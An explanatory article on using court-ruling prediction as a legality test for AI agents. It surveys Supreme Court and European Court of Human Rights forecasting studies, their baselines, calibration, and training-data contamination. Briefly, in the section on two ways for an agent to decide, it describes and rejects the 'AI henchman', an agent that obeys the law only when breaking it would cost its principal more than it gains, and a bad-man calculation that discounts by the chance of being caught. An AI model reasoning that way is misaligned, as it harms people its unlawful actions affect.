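# Predicting court rulings as a test of legality for AI agents

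## The proposal: let the agent ask what a court would decide

Legal judgment prediction means forecasting court rulings from a description of a case, usually with a statistical or machine-learning model. *Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP) Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI Legal Reasoning* (Eliot, 2020) traces quantitative attempts to predict US Supreme Court rulings back to 1957, and lawyers make informal predictions whenever they tell a client how a lawsuit is likely to go. Legal scholars have recently considered using such predictions to test whether an AI agent's actions are legal. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals by taking actions, such as sending messages, making contracts or running software, with little step-by-step direction. If it has to obey the law, it needs some way to decide whether its next action is lawful, often with no lawyer at hand. One proposal is that the agent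 should predict how a court would rule on the action and use that prediction to decide. Whether this would work depends partly on how accurate the predictions are, and partly on whether a prediction good enough for planning a lawsuit is also good enough for guiding conduct.

### Why reading the statute may not be enough

Suppose a retailer tells its agent to collect a competitor's prices from its website every night. The obvious U.S. law to check is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal statute against hacking. The act, codified at *Title 18 § 1030* of the U.S. Code, makes it an offense to intentionally access a computer "without authorization", or to exceed authorized access, and so obtain information from a "protected computer". Protected computers include any computer used in interstate commerce or communication, such as a retailer's web server. A first offense carries up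 to one year in prison, or up to five if the offender acted for commercial advantage. A victim can also sue if, for example, its losses over a year reach $5,000.

The answer therefore depends on whether the agent has authorization. The statute defines fourteen terms, but "access" and "without authorization" are not among them. It does define exceeding authorized access, but that definition depends on whether the person is "entitled" to the information, which raises the same question again.

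Court decisions fill part of the gap. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that a platform can revoke an outside company's access even if users have shared their passwords with that company. Anyone who continues after a cease-and-desist letter lacks authorization, according to the law firm Jones Day's summary of the rule, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). In 2022, the same court ruled in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* on scraping, the automated copying of data from web pages. It found that the statute likely does not bar scraping a public website against the owner's wishes, according to Crocker's *Scraping Public Websites (Still) Isn’t a Crime, Court of Appeals Declares* (2022), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an advocacy group.

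The retailer's agent might stop there and start copying. But according to a footnote in Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), another law firm's briefing, when the case went back to the trial court, the judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles. The dispute ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent injunction. An agent that had checked only the hacking statute would have missed the contract claim that hiQ lost.

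*Amazon v. Perplexity* is a case about an AI agent under the hacking statute. The AI company Perplexity offers a browser, Comet, with an assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant sends screenshots of the browser window to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions, while the browser itself exchanges data with Amazon. Amazon sued in November 2025, after telling Perplexity that its AI products had no permission to use the store. In March 2026 a federal district court applied the *Power Ventures* rule to an AI agent for the first time and granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order barring the assistant from Amazon's site.

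The Ninth Circuit set that order aside on August 4, 2026. The judges reasoned that the statute applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and that "whoever" means a person. They classed the assistant as a tool and concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers through the user's own browser. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as finding "little to no existing caselaw" on how to assign responsibility for AI agents. They confined the holding to this statute and this product and left Amazon free to restrict access through its terms of service. In September the court let the ruling stand, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

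Two courts had interpreted the same statute in the same dispute and reached opposite results within five months. An agent that interpreted the statute for itself in April 2026 could have defended either result.

### Holmes and the bad man

Lawyers have long dealt with such gaps by asking what judges will do. Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., then a judge on the highest court of Massachusetts and later a US Supreme Court justice, developed this practice into a theory in *The Path of the Law*, an 1897 address. He observed that people pay lawyers because judges command the force of the state and clients want to know when they risk running into it. He concluded that the object of legal study is prediction, and that its raw material is the published record of past decisions, the "oracles of the law".

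Holmes advised his audience to look at the law as a bad man would if they wanted to see it clearly. The bad man cares nothing for ethics but wants to stay out of jail and keep his money. He wants to know what the courts of Massachusetts or England are likely to do, not whether a rule follows from reason or morality. Holmes largely agreed, and defined the law as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact, and nothing more pretentious." On this view, called the prediction theory of law, a legal duty is a prediction that a court will make a person suffer for doing or omitting a certain thing. For example, the duty to keep a contract amounts to a prediction that you will have to pay damages if you break it.

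Holmes also had a reason to distrust deduction. "You can give any conclusion a logical form," he told his listeners. He thought that a judgment about competing policies, often an unconscious one, lay behind the logic of a judicial opinion. If he was right, a legal argument can be free of logical error and still reach a different conclusion than judges would, and checking the logic won't reveal the difference.

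Albert Alschuler's *The Descending Trail* (1997) treats the prediction theory and the bad man's perspective as distinct but closely related ideas. The distinction is useful for AI agents because a designer can have an agent ask what a court would decide without giving it the bad man's motives.

### Two ways for an agent to decide

The main proposal comes from *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 law review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues. It argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, should refuse illegal orders and should also refuse to carry out lawful orders by illegal means. The article contrasts such agents with the "AI henchman", which is loyal only to its principal, the person or body it acts for. A henchman obeys the law only when it expects a violation to do its principal more harm than good. The article equates the henchman with Holmes's bad man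 and rejects it as a pattern for design. A law-following agent should instead behave like someone who accepts legal rules as binding. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart criticized the prediction theory for overlooking this attitude.

An agent disposed to follow the law still has to find out what the law requires. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and their co-authors Janna Tay and Christoph Winter end their paper with ten research questions, and the fourth is how the agent should decide whether an action it is considering is likely to violate the law.

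The agent could rely on its own legal reasoning. This was not feasible when scholars imagined translating each law into code by hand, but current models can read statutes and cases and argue from them. The article identifies two difficulties. First, the agent might reach radically unorthodox conclusions, and acting on them could threaten the stability of the legal order. The danger would presumably grow with the number of copies of one model acting on the same reading. Second, the law may be indeterminate in some cases, so that reasoning yields no answer. People overseeing the agent also need to be able to tell a good-faith interpretation from a rationalization, and Holmes's remark about logical form suggests that this could be hard.

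Alternatively, the agent could act on its prediction of how a court would likely decide. O'Keefe and colleagues call this option "more intuitively appealing" because it ties the agent's decisions to an existing human authority. Courts settle disputes when the law is controversial or unclear, and conscientious people give weight to judicial interpretations even where no judgment binds them. Judges make such predictions too. When a federal court must apply state law and finds no clear state precedent, it estimates how the state's highest court would rule. O'Keefe and colleagues allow that prediction may be a justified way to act under legal uncertainty even if Holmes's theory is wrong about what law is.

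The four authors nevertheless leave the question open. They note practical limits, such as rules that bind the executive branch but rarely reach a court, and say only that an agent's decisions might "sometimes" involve predicting a ruling.

More than forty scholars discussed the wider proposal for law-following AI at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) call judgment prediction "one crucial task" for law-following agents, since designers may want an agent to judge legality by predicting how a court would rule. One argument for automating this task is that an agent that had to consult a human lawyer on every legal question would be much less useful. The proceedings, which do not claim to record a consensus, add that prediction is "not the whole picture" because legal systems also depend on explanations.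 A user whose order the agent has refused can do little with only an 80% probability that a court would find the action illegal.

Another advantage of predicting rulings is that the agent needs no position of its own on how to interpret the law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists the method of interpretation among the choices that designers of law-compliant AI face, such as whether the system should stick to a statute's wording or give weight to its purpose. An agent that predicts rulings doesn't have to make this choice, because its forecasts reflect whatever mixture of methods the judges use. The forecasts also reflect the judges' mistakes.

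### From a planned action to an answer

A system along these lines needs a predictor, meaning any statistical or language model that takes a description of a case and returns a ruling or a probability of a ruling. When an agent treats the predictor's output as the answer to the question whether an action is lawful, the predictor is serving as a compliance oracle. With invented figures, the retailer's price collection would pass through it like this:

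1. The agent forms a plan: copy 40,000 prices a night from the competitor's public pages for three months, although the competitor has sent a letter telling the retailer to stop.
2. It describes the plan as a hypothetical case, with a plaintiff, a defendant, a court, a legal claim and a set of facts. Here there are two versions, one under the hacking statute and one for breach of the website's terms.
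3. The predictor reads each version and returns the probability that the court would rule against the retailer: 8% on the hacking claim and 55% on the contract claim.
4. The agent compares these figures with a threshold, the predicted probability of illegality above which it must refuse or ask a human. Say the threshold is 20%.
5. If both figures were below 20%, the agent would go ahead. The contract claim is above it, so the agent refuses or asks.

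Much depends on the second step, in which the agent has to select the facts that would matter to a court. Holmes remarked that a lawyer leaves out the white hat his client wore when making a contract, because the hat won't change what the court does. The relevant details are not always obvious. The competitor's letter could matter a great deal under *Power Ventures*. The outcome of the Perplexity case depended on which machine exchanged data with Amazon, a point of software design that a short summary could easily omit. The agent must also choose the court. Kolt and colleagues list several possible jurisdictions, including where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is based, and where the people it affects are located.

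The probability in the third step is the probability of a ruling if the competitor sued and the judge reached the question. Holmes's bad man would then multiply it by the chance of being sued. If he put that chance at 2%, his risk on the contract claim would fall from 55% to about 1%, and he would start copying. A law-following agent ignores the chance of getting caught when it makes this calculation.

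### How to score a predictor

Most evidence on how well predictors work comes from studies of decided cases, and the outcomes in those studies are rarely "lawful" or "unlawful". An appeal court reviews a lower court's decision and may affirm it (leave it standing), reverse it (overturn it) or vacate it (set it aside). None of these outcomes shows by itself whose conduct was lawful. In *hiQ*, the Ninth Circuit affirmed an injunction in the scraper's favor, while Perplexity won because the same court vacated an injunction against it. A correct forecast of "affirm" therefore helps an agent only once someone has worked out what the lower court decided. At the European Court of Human Rights, a finding of "violation" means that a state has breached an article of the European Convention on Human Rights. That is closer to a verdict on conduct, although the conduct is a government's.

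Accuracy is the share of cases a predictor gets right. If it forecasts 100 appeals and gets 72 right, its accuracy is 72%.

The figure means little without a baseline, the score of a trivial rule. Suppose the court reversed in 65 of those 100 appeals. Always answering "reverse" would score 65%, so the predictor gains seven points over the baseline. Baselines matter even more for conduct. If five of the 100 actions an agent considers are unlawful, a rule that calls everything lawful is 95% accurate, but it clears all five unlawful actions. These false clearances are the errors that a compliance oracle exists to prevent.

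Because the agent acts on a probability, the predictor should be judged on calibration as well as accuracy. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. Suppose the predictor gave 20 appeals a 70% chance of reversal. If the court reversed in 14 of them, the predictor is well calibrated at that level. If the court reversed in only 10, the predictor was overconfident, and a threshold based on its probabilities would be in the wrong place.

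The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where a reversal counts as 1 and any other result as 0. A forecast of 80% for an appeal that ends in reversal contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. A forecast of 60% for one that ends in affirmance contributes (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36. The average of the two is 0.20. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The score also reflects how well a forecaster distinguishes between cases, which calibration alone does not measure. A forecaster who gave every one of the 100 appeals a 65% chance of reversal would be perfectly calibrated, because 65 of them were reversed, but would not have identified which appeals were more likely to succeed. That forecaster's Brier score would be about 0.23, and a predictor must score lower than that for its probabilities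 to be more useful than the court's average reversal rate.

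## Predicting the US Supreme Court

The US Supreme Court is convenient to forecast because the same nine justices hear nearly every case, they question the lawyers in public, and the Court usually reports how each justice voted. Its annual term begins in October and normally ends by early July, so the 2024 term ran from October 2024 to the summer of 2025. In *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (2016), Daniel Martin Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman identify two things a forecaster can predict in each case: whether the Court as a whole will affirm or reverse the lower court's decision, and how each justice will vote.

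Predicting justices' votes well does not guarantee predicting case outcomes well, or vice versa. Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, points out that a method can get most votes in a case right and still name the wrong winner if it mispredicts a justice whose vote decides the majority. In a 5–4 case, a forecaster who is wrong only about one justice in the majority gets 89% of the votes right but the outcome wrong.

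The baseline for predicting the Court's rulings is unusually high because the justices choose which appeals to hear. They rarely take a case when they think the lower court was right, so they reverse most of the decisions they review. Isgur, in *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court*, puts the historical reversal rate at about 70%, so someone who knows no law can predict about seven in ten outcomes by always guessing reversal.

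### Decision trees against legal experts

Theodore Ruger and three colleagues compared a statistical model with legal experts at forecasting the Supreme Court's 2002 term rulings before they came out. They published the results in 2004, and *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) summarizes them. The model used six facts about each case: the court it came from, the area of law, the type of party appealing, the type of opposing party, whether the decision below leaned liberal or conservative, and whether the appealing party made a constitutional claim. It did not use the lawyers' written arguments or the law itself.

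The researchers built classification trees from these facts. A classification tree is a series of questions that sorts past votes into groups, chosen to make the votes in each group as alike as possible. In an invented example, the tree for one justice might start with whether the lower court's decision was liberal. If it was, the tree predicts a vote to reverse. If it wasn't, the next question might be whether the case came from the Ninth Circuit, and so on. The prediction for a new case is the majority vote of the group it ends up in.

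The experts were 71 law professors and 12 appellate lawyers, who forecast only cases in their own fields. They had to answer before oral argument, the hearing at which the justices question each side's lawyers, so they knew little more about the course of the case than the model did. The model predicted 67% of the justices' individual votes correctly, and the experts 68%. The model predicted the outcome correctly in 75% of cases, and the experts in 59%, or 66% when scored by their majority view in each case. Since the model and the experts missed about the same share of votes, the experts' mistakes must have fallen more often on the votes that decided cases.

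That was a single term, and the advantage has not lasted. When Stiglitz applied a slightly simplified version of the method to the 2024 term, it got 72% of cases right, compared with 73% for always answering "reverse".

### A method for any term

Katz, Bommarito and Blackman wanted a method that would work for any justice in any period. They used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random part of the data. The inputs came from the Supreme Court Database, a collection of facts about past cases that researchers code by hand. According to The Living Library, a research digest, the model used 16 facts about each vote, such as the justice who cast it, the term, the kind of issue, and the court the case came from.

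The forest predicted each term from 1816 to 2015 using only data from earlier terms, as a real forecaster would have to. Each term's votes were then added to the training data for the next. The model correctly predicted 70.2% of about 28,000 decisions and 71.9% of about 240,000 votes.

For comparison, the Court reversed in 63% of cases over the last 35 of those terms. A harder baseline was a simple rule tuned using the known outcomes. The model beat it by nearly 5% over the past century, according to the abstract, which Best Practice AI quotes.

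Some of the model's inputs were facts that nobody knows when a case is argued, such as the decision date. A divided Court may take longer to rule, so the date can help predict the result. This is mild leakage, where information about the outcome gets into a predictor's inputs. Stiglitz reran the model on the 2024 term and got 75% of cases right. With only the inputs known at the time of argument, the figure fell to 73%, the same as always answering "reverse". He tested only 56 cases, so the drop is probably a single case.

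### Questions from the bench

Oral argument may offer better evidence. In a 2005 article, John Roberts, now the Chief Justice, counted the questions in 28 cases and found that the side asked more questions lost 86% of the time. In 2019, Aaron Kaufman, Peter Kraft and Maya Sen included this kind of information in a model that used boosted decision trees, which are built one after another, each fitted mainly to the cases that the earlier trees got wrong. The model correctly predicted 74% of cases from 2005 to 2015.

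Their test was easier than the one Katz and his co-authors used, because Kaufman and his colleagues divided the cases into training and test sets at random. The model could therefore train on some cases from a term and predict others from the same term. Stiglitz objects that cases in one term have a lot in common, including the public mood, relations among the justices and the government's attitude toward the Court. Training on some of a term's rulings thus gives a model information about the rest that no forecaster could have had in advance. It is unclear how much this inflated the 74%.

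### A language model trained on the justices' votes

Stiglitz's Experience Model is the most fully documented recent attempt. It starts from documents that exist when oral argument ends: the lower court's decision, the briefs (written arguments) from the parties and outside groups, and the transcript of the argument. It uses no press commentary or facts about when the Court ruled.

Large language models first turn these documents into a structured summary. The summary covers the legal issues, the likely consequences of adopting one rule or another, the lower court, and how each justice behaved at argument, including how often the justice questioned each side, how friendly the questions were and who interrupted whom. Stiglitz then fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open-weight language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, to predict whether a given justice will vote to reverse in a given case.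 Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower task. The training data were votes from the 2010 to 2023 terms, and the training took three to four hours on one graphics processor.

The model gives a probability for each justice, and a simulation turns the nine probabilities into a forecast for the case. It draws nine votes at random according to those probabilities and repeats this 10,000 times. The share of runs with a majority for reversal is the predicted probability of reversal. The simulation must also allow for justices who tend to vote together. If each justice has a 60% chance of voting to reverse, a majority for reversal forms about 73% of the time when they vote independently, but only 60% of the time when they always vote as a bloc. Stiglitz estimated the strength of this dependence from data outside the test term.

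He then tested the model on the 2024 term, which he had kept out of training. It correctly predicted 74% of votes and 82% of cases. Always answering "reverse" would have been right for 65% of votes and 73% of cases.

The model got only five more cases right than the baseline, which always predicts reversal. The test covered 56 cases, of which the Court reversed in 41 and affirmed in 15. The error rates that Stiglitz reports imply that the model differed from the baseline in only nine cases, where it predicted an affirmance, and that it was right in seven of them. Nine tosses of a fair coin would produce seven or more heads about 9% of the time, so the gain could be luck. A standard 95% confidence interval around the model's 82% accuracy runs from about 70% to 90%, which includes the baseline's accuracy. Stiglitz warns that the sample is small, and he posted live forecasts for the 2025 term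 as a further test.

### How good the probabilities are

Stiglitz reports calibration as well as accuracy, which he believes earlier Supreme Court studies did not do. His model's Brier score is 0.17 for votes and 0.16 for cases. He compares the score for votes with a weak baseline of 0.35, the result of predicting with certainty that every vote will be to reverse. Assigning every vote the term's actual reversal rate would score about 0.23, and doing the same for cases would score about 0.20. The model beats these baselines too, but by much less.

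He also calculates the expected calibration error, which is roughly the average gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency. He sorts the forecasts into ten groups by probability and compares the average forecast in each group with the actual share of votes to reverse. The gap is 5.8 percentage points for votes. For cases it is 9 points, using three groups because there were too few cases for ten. Case forecasts made with at least 75% confidence were all correct, but most forecasts were less confident, with an average probability of reversal of about 65%.

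These are good results for a model of this kind, but they concern confident predictions of reversal in a term when nearly three quarters of the cases ended in reversal. The model did much worse on affirmances, missing eight of the 15, including five of the six unanimous ones. Stiglitz attributes this to the model defaulting to the usual result when it finds no strong signal in the case. That default is sensible if the aim is to get as many cases right as possible, but it works poorly when the unusual result is the one that matters.

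### Which cases are hard

Accuracy varied widely by area of law. The model correctly predicted all eight civil rights cases and 11 of 12 cases on judicial power (what courts may decide), but only six of ten on criminal procedure.

For an agent that trades, makes contracts or runs a business, the most relevant category in the Supreme Court Database is probably "economic activity". The model was right in 12 of those 16 cases, or 75%. But the detailed figures imply that it predicted reversal in all 16, so it did exactly as well as a rule of always predicting reversal. The 82% therefore reflects no skill in that area, though 16 cases are too few to show that economic disputes are hard to forecast in general.

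The model did better on some closely divided cases than on more lopsided ones. It was right in eight of nine cases that split 6–3, often along familiar ideological lines, and in six of ten that ended 7–2. It was also right in 90% of the cases decided in June, when the Court tends to issue its most controversial rulings, compared with two thirds of those decided from March to May. A controversial case can be easy to forecast if the justices' positions are already well known, while technical questions can be harder because the justices may not have firm views beforehand.

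Justices' ideology can also lead the model to wrong predictions. *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* concerned a Texas law that requires websites with sexually explicit material to check visitors' ages. The model predicted that Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito would vote against the law, probably because the conservative justices have often struck down regulations under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. But Thomas wrote the opinion upholding the law, and Alito joined it.

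### What is left without oral argument

Stiglitz trained a second version of the model on the same material without the argument transcripts. Accuracy on votes fell from 74% to 70%. Accuracy on cases fell from 82% to 71%, slightly below the baseline. This version correctly predicted only three of the 15 affirmances.

The effect of transcripts differed from justice to justice. They raised accuracy by ten points or more for Sonia Sotomayor, Ketanji Brown Jackson and Neil Gorsuch. Without them, the model predicted Gorsuch's vote correctly only about 55% of the time. Transcripts made little difference for Thomas, Alito, Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett. Perhaps some justices reveal their views when they ask questions and others don't.

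Without transcripts, the model still beat the baseline by five points on individual votes. On case outcomes, which an agent would need to predict, the whole gain over the baseline depended on transcripts showing how the judges reacted to the case. This is the article's most important result for anyone who wants to use such a model as a guide to conduct, because an agent deciding whether to act has no transcript. It also lacks the briefs and a lower court's decision, which were available even to the version without transcripts.

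### The human crowd

In 2009 Josh Blackman, a law professor who co-wrote the random forest study, launched FantasySCOTUS, an online game in which players predict each justice's vote. He later co-wrote *Crowdsourcing Accurately and Robustly Predicts Supreme Court Decisions*, which uses more than 600,000 predictions from more than 7,000 participants in a prediction tournament.

In the 2024 term, the combined predictions of FantasySCOTUS players were right in 76.36% of cases, down from 83.05% the term before, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025). Stiglitz's model did better that term, at 82%, but the difference is only about three cases. The players did better on individual votes, at 81% against the model's 74%. They also had the advantage of more time, because they can read commentary and change their predictions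 until just before the ruling, whereas the model's predictions are final when oral argument ends.

The winner that year, Kirill Muzyka, scored 4,840 of a possible 4,950 points, which at ten points a vote means he predicted 484 of 495 votes correctly, or about 98%. Muzyka, a master's student in political science with no US legal training, said he relies mainly on oral argument. He listens for friendly questions, because justices press both sides on weak points but rarely help the side they will vote against. When he is still unsure, he looks at a justice's earlier decisions and general philosophy. He found technical questions about statutes harder to predict than famous constitutional disputes, which matches the pattern in Stiglitz's results.

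His score is a reason not to treat 82% as a ceiling, but it was the best result in a large field, and nobody knew beforehand which player to follow. An agent could only use a forecaster who had already shown skill in earlier terms.

Blackman's own algorithm was about 70% accurate at its peak around 2016. In *do you think we should ask Claude to decide this case?* on The Volokh Conspiracy, he writes that an AI agent can now forecast a case far more accurately than his algorithm did after hours of preparation. He gives no test results, and measuring such agents' accuracy is harder than it seems.

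### Cases the model already knows

A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, called the cutoff. Supreme Court rulings generate a lot of text, including the opinions themselves, news reports, law firm briefings, textbooks and blog posts. A model with a cutoff in 2026 has probably been trained on text about the outcome of every major case from the 2024 term. If someone asks it to "predict" one of those outcomes, it can reproduce the answer from its training data. Researchers call this problem training-data contamination. A random forest does not have this problem because it uses only the table of features that its designers supply.

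The facts of a case usually identify it, even when the question omits its name. The clearest evidence comes from *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 110 cases in which the justices had split. The models received only a summary of the facts and a yes-or-no legal question. On average, they matched the Court's answer in 90.88% of cases, compared with 57.27% for always choosing the more common answer. Claude Opus 5 reached almost 97%.

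Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models mostly recalled the judgments rather than forecasting them. A forecast this accurate would be remarkable, because the justices disagreed on every case and the models had no briefs or transcripts.

The second half of the experiment shows how strongly a remembered outcome can influence a model's answer. Each model received a profile of one unnamed justice, based on that justice's past opinions, with scores on 14 questions such as whether judges should follow a law's text or its purpose. The model had to say how this justice would answer the legal question in the case. Each case came up twice, once for the justice who wrote the Court's opinion and once for the one who wrote the dissent. Since these two justices gave opposite answers, a model that ignored the profile would score exactly 50%.

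With the profiles, average accuracy was 61.74%, and the best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 71.21%, so the models made some use of the justices' legal philosophy. But they were right about the author of the Court's opinion 83% of the time and about the dissenter only 41% of the time, and they often stayed with the answer that had won. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot cleanly separate memory of particular cases from general patterns of reasoning, and they suggest tests with unfamiliar cases.

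A score therefore counts as evidence of forecasting only if the Court ruled after the model's cutoff and the model could not look up the result during the test. Stiglitz's main model, Llama 3.1, passes because Meta released it in July 2024, before the 2024 term began. However, he used other, unnamed "frontier" models to prepare the case summaries, and if any of them had access to the outcomes of the 2024 cases, the summaries could have contained hints. He reports no sign that this happened.

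The safest method is to publish the forecast before the ruling. The National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) did this for *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about police use of Google location data to find a bank robber. In June 2026, after the argument, the testers gave three commercial legal AI products the same documents and instructions. All three predicted that the Court would reverse, two by 5–4 and one by 7–2, although 14 of the 15 judges on the lower court had voted to affirm.

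The Court later ruled 6–3 that obtaining the location records was a search under the Constitution, as Chatrie had argued. Feldman notes that the Associated Press had the impression after the argument that the justices would allow the practice. The three products predicted the answer to the main question better than the reporters did, though none predicted the right vote count. This was only one case, with one run per product, and always answering "reverse" would have given the same prediction.

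### Asking a general-purpose model

A general-purpose language model can now forecast a ruling without fine-tuning. A user gives it the documents in a case and asks what the Court will do. Amit Haim and colleagues tried this with several models on the 2023 term and reported accuracy between 76% and 82%, depending on the model, in a 2026 manuscript that Stiglitz discusses in a footnote. This is close to Stiglitz's result and slightly below the FantasySCOTUS crowd's accuracy for the same term. However, the Court finished the 2023 term in the summer of 2024, so a model with a later training cutoff may have seen the rulings it was asked to predict.

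Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, avoid most of this problem by testing models released before the 2025 term opened on every case argued that term. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. They found some of the predictions surprisingly accurate but concluded that the usual measures made the models look better than they were. Much of the accuracy on individual votes reflected the Court's usual ideological split. A model can get many votes right without understanding the case, just by assuming that the conservative justices will vote one way and the liberal justices the other.

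The same assumption led the four models to predict ideological splits too often, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court settled on narrow, technical grounds. Isgur found something similar when she gave a popular AI model the briefs from the 2024 term. It predicted that 21% of the cases would be unanimous and 42% would end 6–3. In fact, 42% were unanimous and 15% ended 6–3. She blames the press coverage that models learn from, which increasingly describes the justices in party terms.

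Isgur concludes that language models are bad at predicting outcomes, but her figures are about vote counts. A model that predicts a 6–3 reversal has still predicted the winner if the Court reverses unanimously. The mistake would matter more to an agent that needs the reasons for a ruling. If the case depends on the wording of a statute, a forecast based on the justices' politics misleads the agent about which facts to change.

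*The Economist* has run the best-known public experiment, SCOTUSbot. According to Village Magazine, the first version used briefs and oral arguments, ran each case ten times, and sometimes analyzed the wrong case. The current version builds a "digital twin" of each justice from votes, speeches and writings. The Economist's *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump* (2026) describes the two earlier versions as "reasonably accurate" on important rulings but gives no score. The bot predicted an 8–1 loss for the Trump administration in *Trump v. Barbara*, on whether a president can restrict birthright citizenship. The administration did lose, but this was easy to predict because the *Washington Post* had rated its chances as extremely low before the argument.

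Good Judgment Open, a forecasting website, hosted a contest between people and language models on prominent cases of the 2025 term. The contest closed on July 1, 2026, and no results appear to be public. Justice Sotomayor said that AI's ability to foresee rulings shows that the justices are "way too predictable", according to the Washington Examiner's *Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings ‘shows we’re way too predictable’*.

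Stronger models have since replaced the ones Stillwell and Harrington tested, and they may well forecast better. Zheng and colleagues' figures for newer models can't show whether they do, because the models' training data probably covered the cases used in the study. A fair test would need rulings from the 2026 term, which began in October.

### Accuracy beside the baseline

The last column below gives the share of cases a forecaster would get right by always answering "reverse". For tests on terms up to 2015, this is the average for the 35 terms ending in 2015, which is only a rough guide to any single term. For the 2023 term, it is the historical rate that Isgur cites. The final row measures memory rather than forecasting, and its baseline is always giving the more common answer.

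| Predictor | Test | Votes right | Cases right | Baseline for cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruger and colleagues, classification trees | 2002 term | 67% | 75% | about 63% |
| Ruger and colleagues, legal experts | 2002 term | 68% | 59% | about 63% |
| Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, random forest | 1816–2015 | 72% | 70% | about 63% |
| Kaufman and colleagues, boosted trees | 2005–2015, random split | – | 74% | about 63% |
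| Classification trees, rerun by Stiglitz | 2024 term | 68% | 72% | 73% |
| Random forest, rerun by Stiglitz with facts known at argument | 2024 term | 68% | 73% | 73% |
| Stiglitz, fine-tuned language model | 2024 term | 74% | 82% | 73% |
| Stiglitz, same model without oral argument | 2024 term | 70% | 71% | 73% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 2024 term | 81% | 76% | 73% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 2023 term | – | 83% | about 70% |
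| Haim and colleagues, prompted language models | 2023 term | – | 76–82% | about 70% |
| Zheng and colleagues, recent models with facts and question only | 110 past divided cases | – | 91% | 57% |

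## Predicting the European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights decides whether states have broken the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that protects civil and political rights. In the usual prediction task, a model receives text about a case and predicts whether the Court found a violation of a Convention article. The defendant is always a state, so the rulings would directly guide only an agent that acts for a government.

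Models that predict European Court of Human Rights rulings mostly use the text of the cases, which the Court publishes in an online database called HUDOC. Most of the older US Supreme Court models instead used facts that researchers had coded by hand. HUDOC holds judgments and some documents from earlier in a case, and the meaning of a model's score depends on which of these it was tested on.

### From application to judgment

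Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, a 2021 paper, describe how a case moves through the Court:

1. **Application.** A person who claims that a state has violated their rights writes to the Court, normally after trying the national courts. The Court does not publish the application.
2. **Admissibility.** The Court rejects most applications without investigating them, for example because they arrived too late. A single judge usually makes this decision.
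3. **Communication.** The Court sends about 15–20% of applications to the government concerned and asks for its response. The document it sends, called a communicated case, summarizes the facts as the applicant describes them and puts questions to the government. In a Hungarian case from 2014, the Court asked whether cramped prison conditions had amounted to inhuman or degrading treatment. These documents are public, and they often appear years before the ruling.
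4. **Judgment.** A committee of three judges, a chamber of seven or a Grand Chamber of seventeen decides the case. The judgment sets out the procedure, the facts, the relevant national law, the Court's legal reasoning and the outcome.

In 2020 the Court dismissed 37,289 applications as inadmissible and decided 1,901 by judgment, about one in twenty of the total. The cases that reach judgment are unusually strong, so the Court finds a violation in most of them. *Judicial Decisions of the European Court of Human Rights discussion* (Chen, 2018) lists the outcomes for nine articles of the Convention, and about 80% are violations. Always predicting "violation" is therefore a strong baseline, much like always predicting "reverse" at the US Supreme Court.

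### 79% from the Court's own account

In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (2016), Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to predict the Court's decisions from text alone. They collected cases on Article 3 (the prohibition of torture and inhuman treatment), Article 6 (fair trials) and Article 8 (private and family life), 584 in total. For each article they chose equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so guessing would be right half the time.

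They turned each case into numbers by counting how often it contained each of the 2,000 most frequent sequences of one to four words. They also grouped sequences that tend to occur in the same cases into 30 topics. A support vector machine then learned a weight for each of these features, with positive weights counting toward a violation and negative weights counting against one. Training looks for the weights that separate violation cases from non-violation cases by the widest margin. To classify a new case, the model multiplies each feature's value by its weight, adds up the results, and predicts a violation if the total is above a cutoff.

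The best version predicted 79% of cases correctly on average. It combined the topics with the section of the judgment on the circumstances of the case. Using that section alone gave 76%, while using only the legal arguments section gave 62%, although many of the cases had no such section. Aletras and his colleagues took this as some support for legal realism, the view that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case and less to legal rules.

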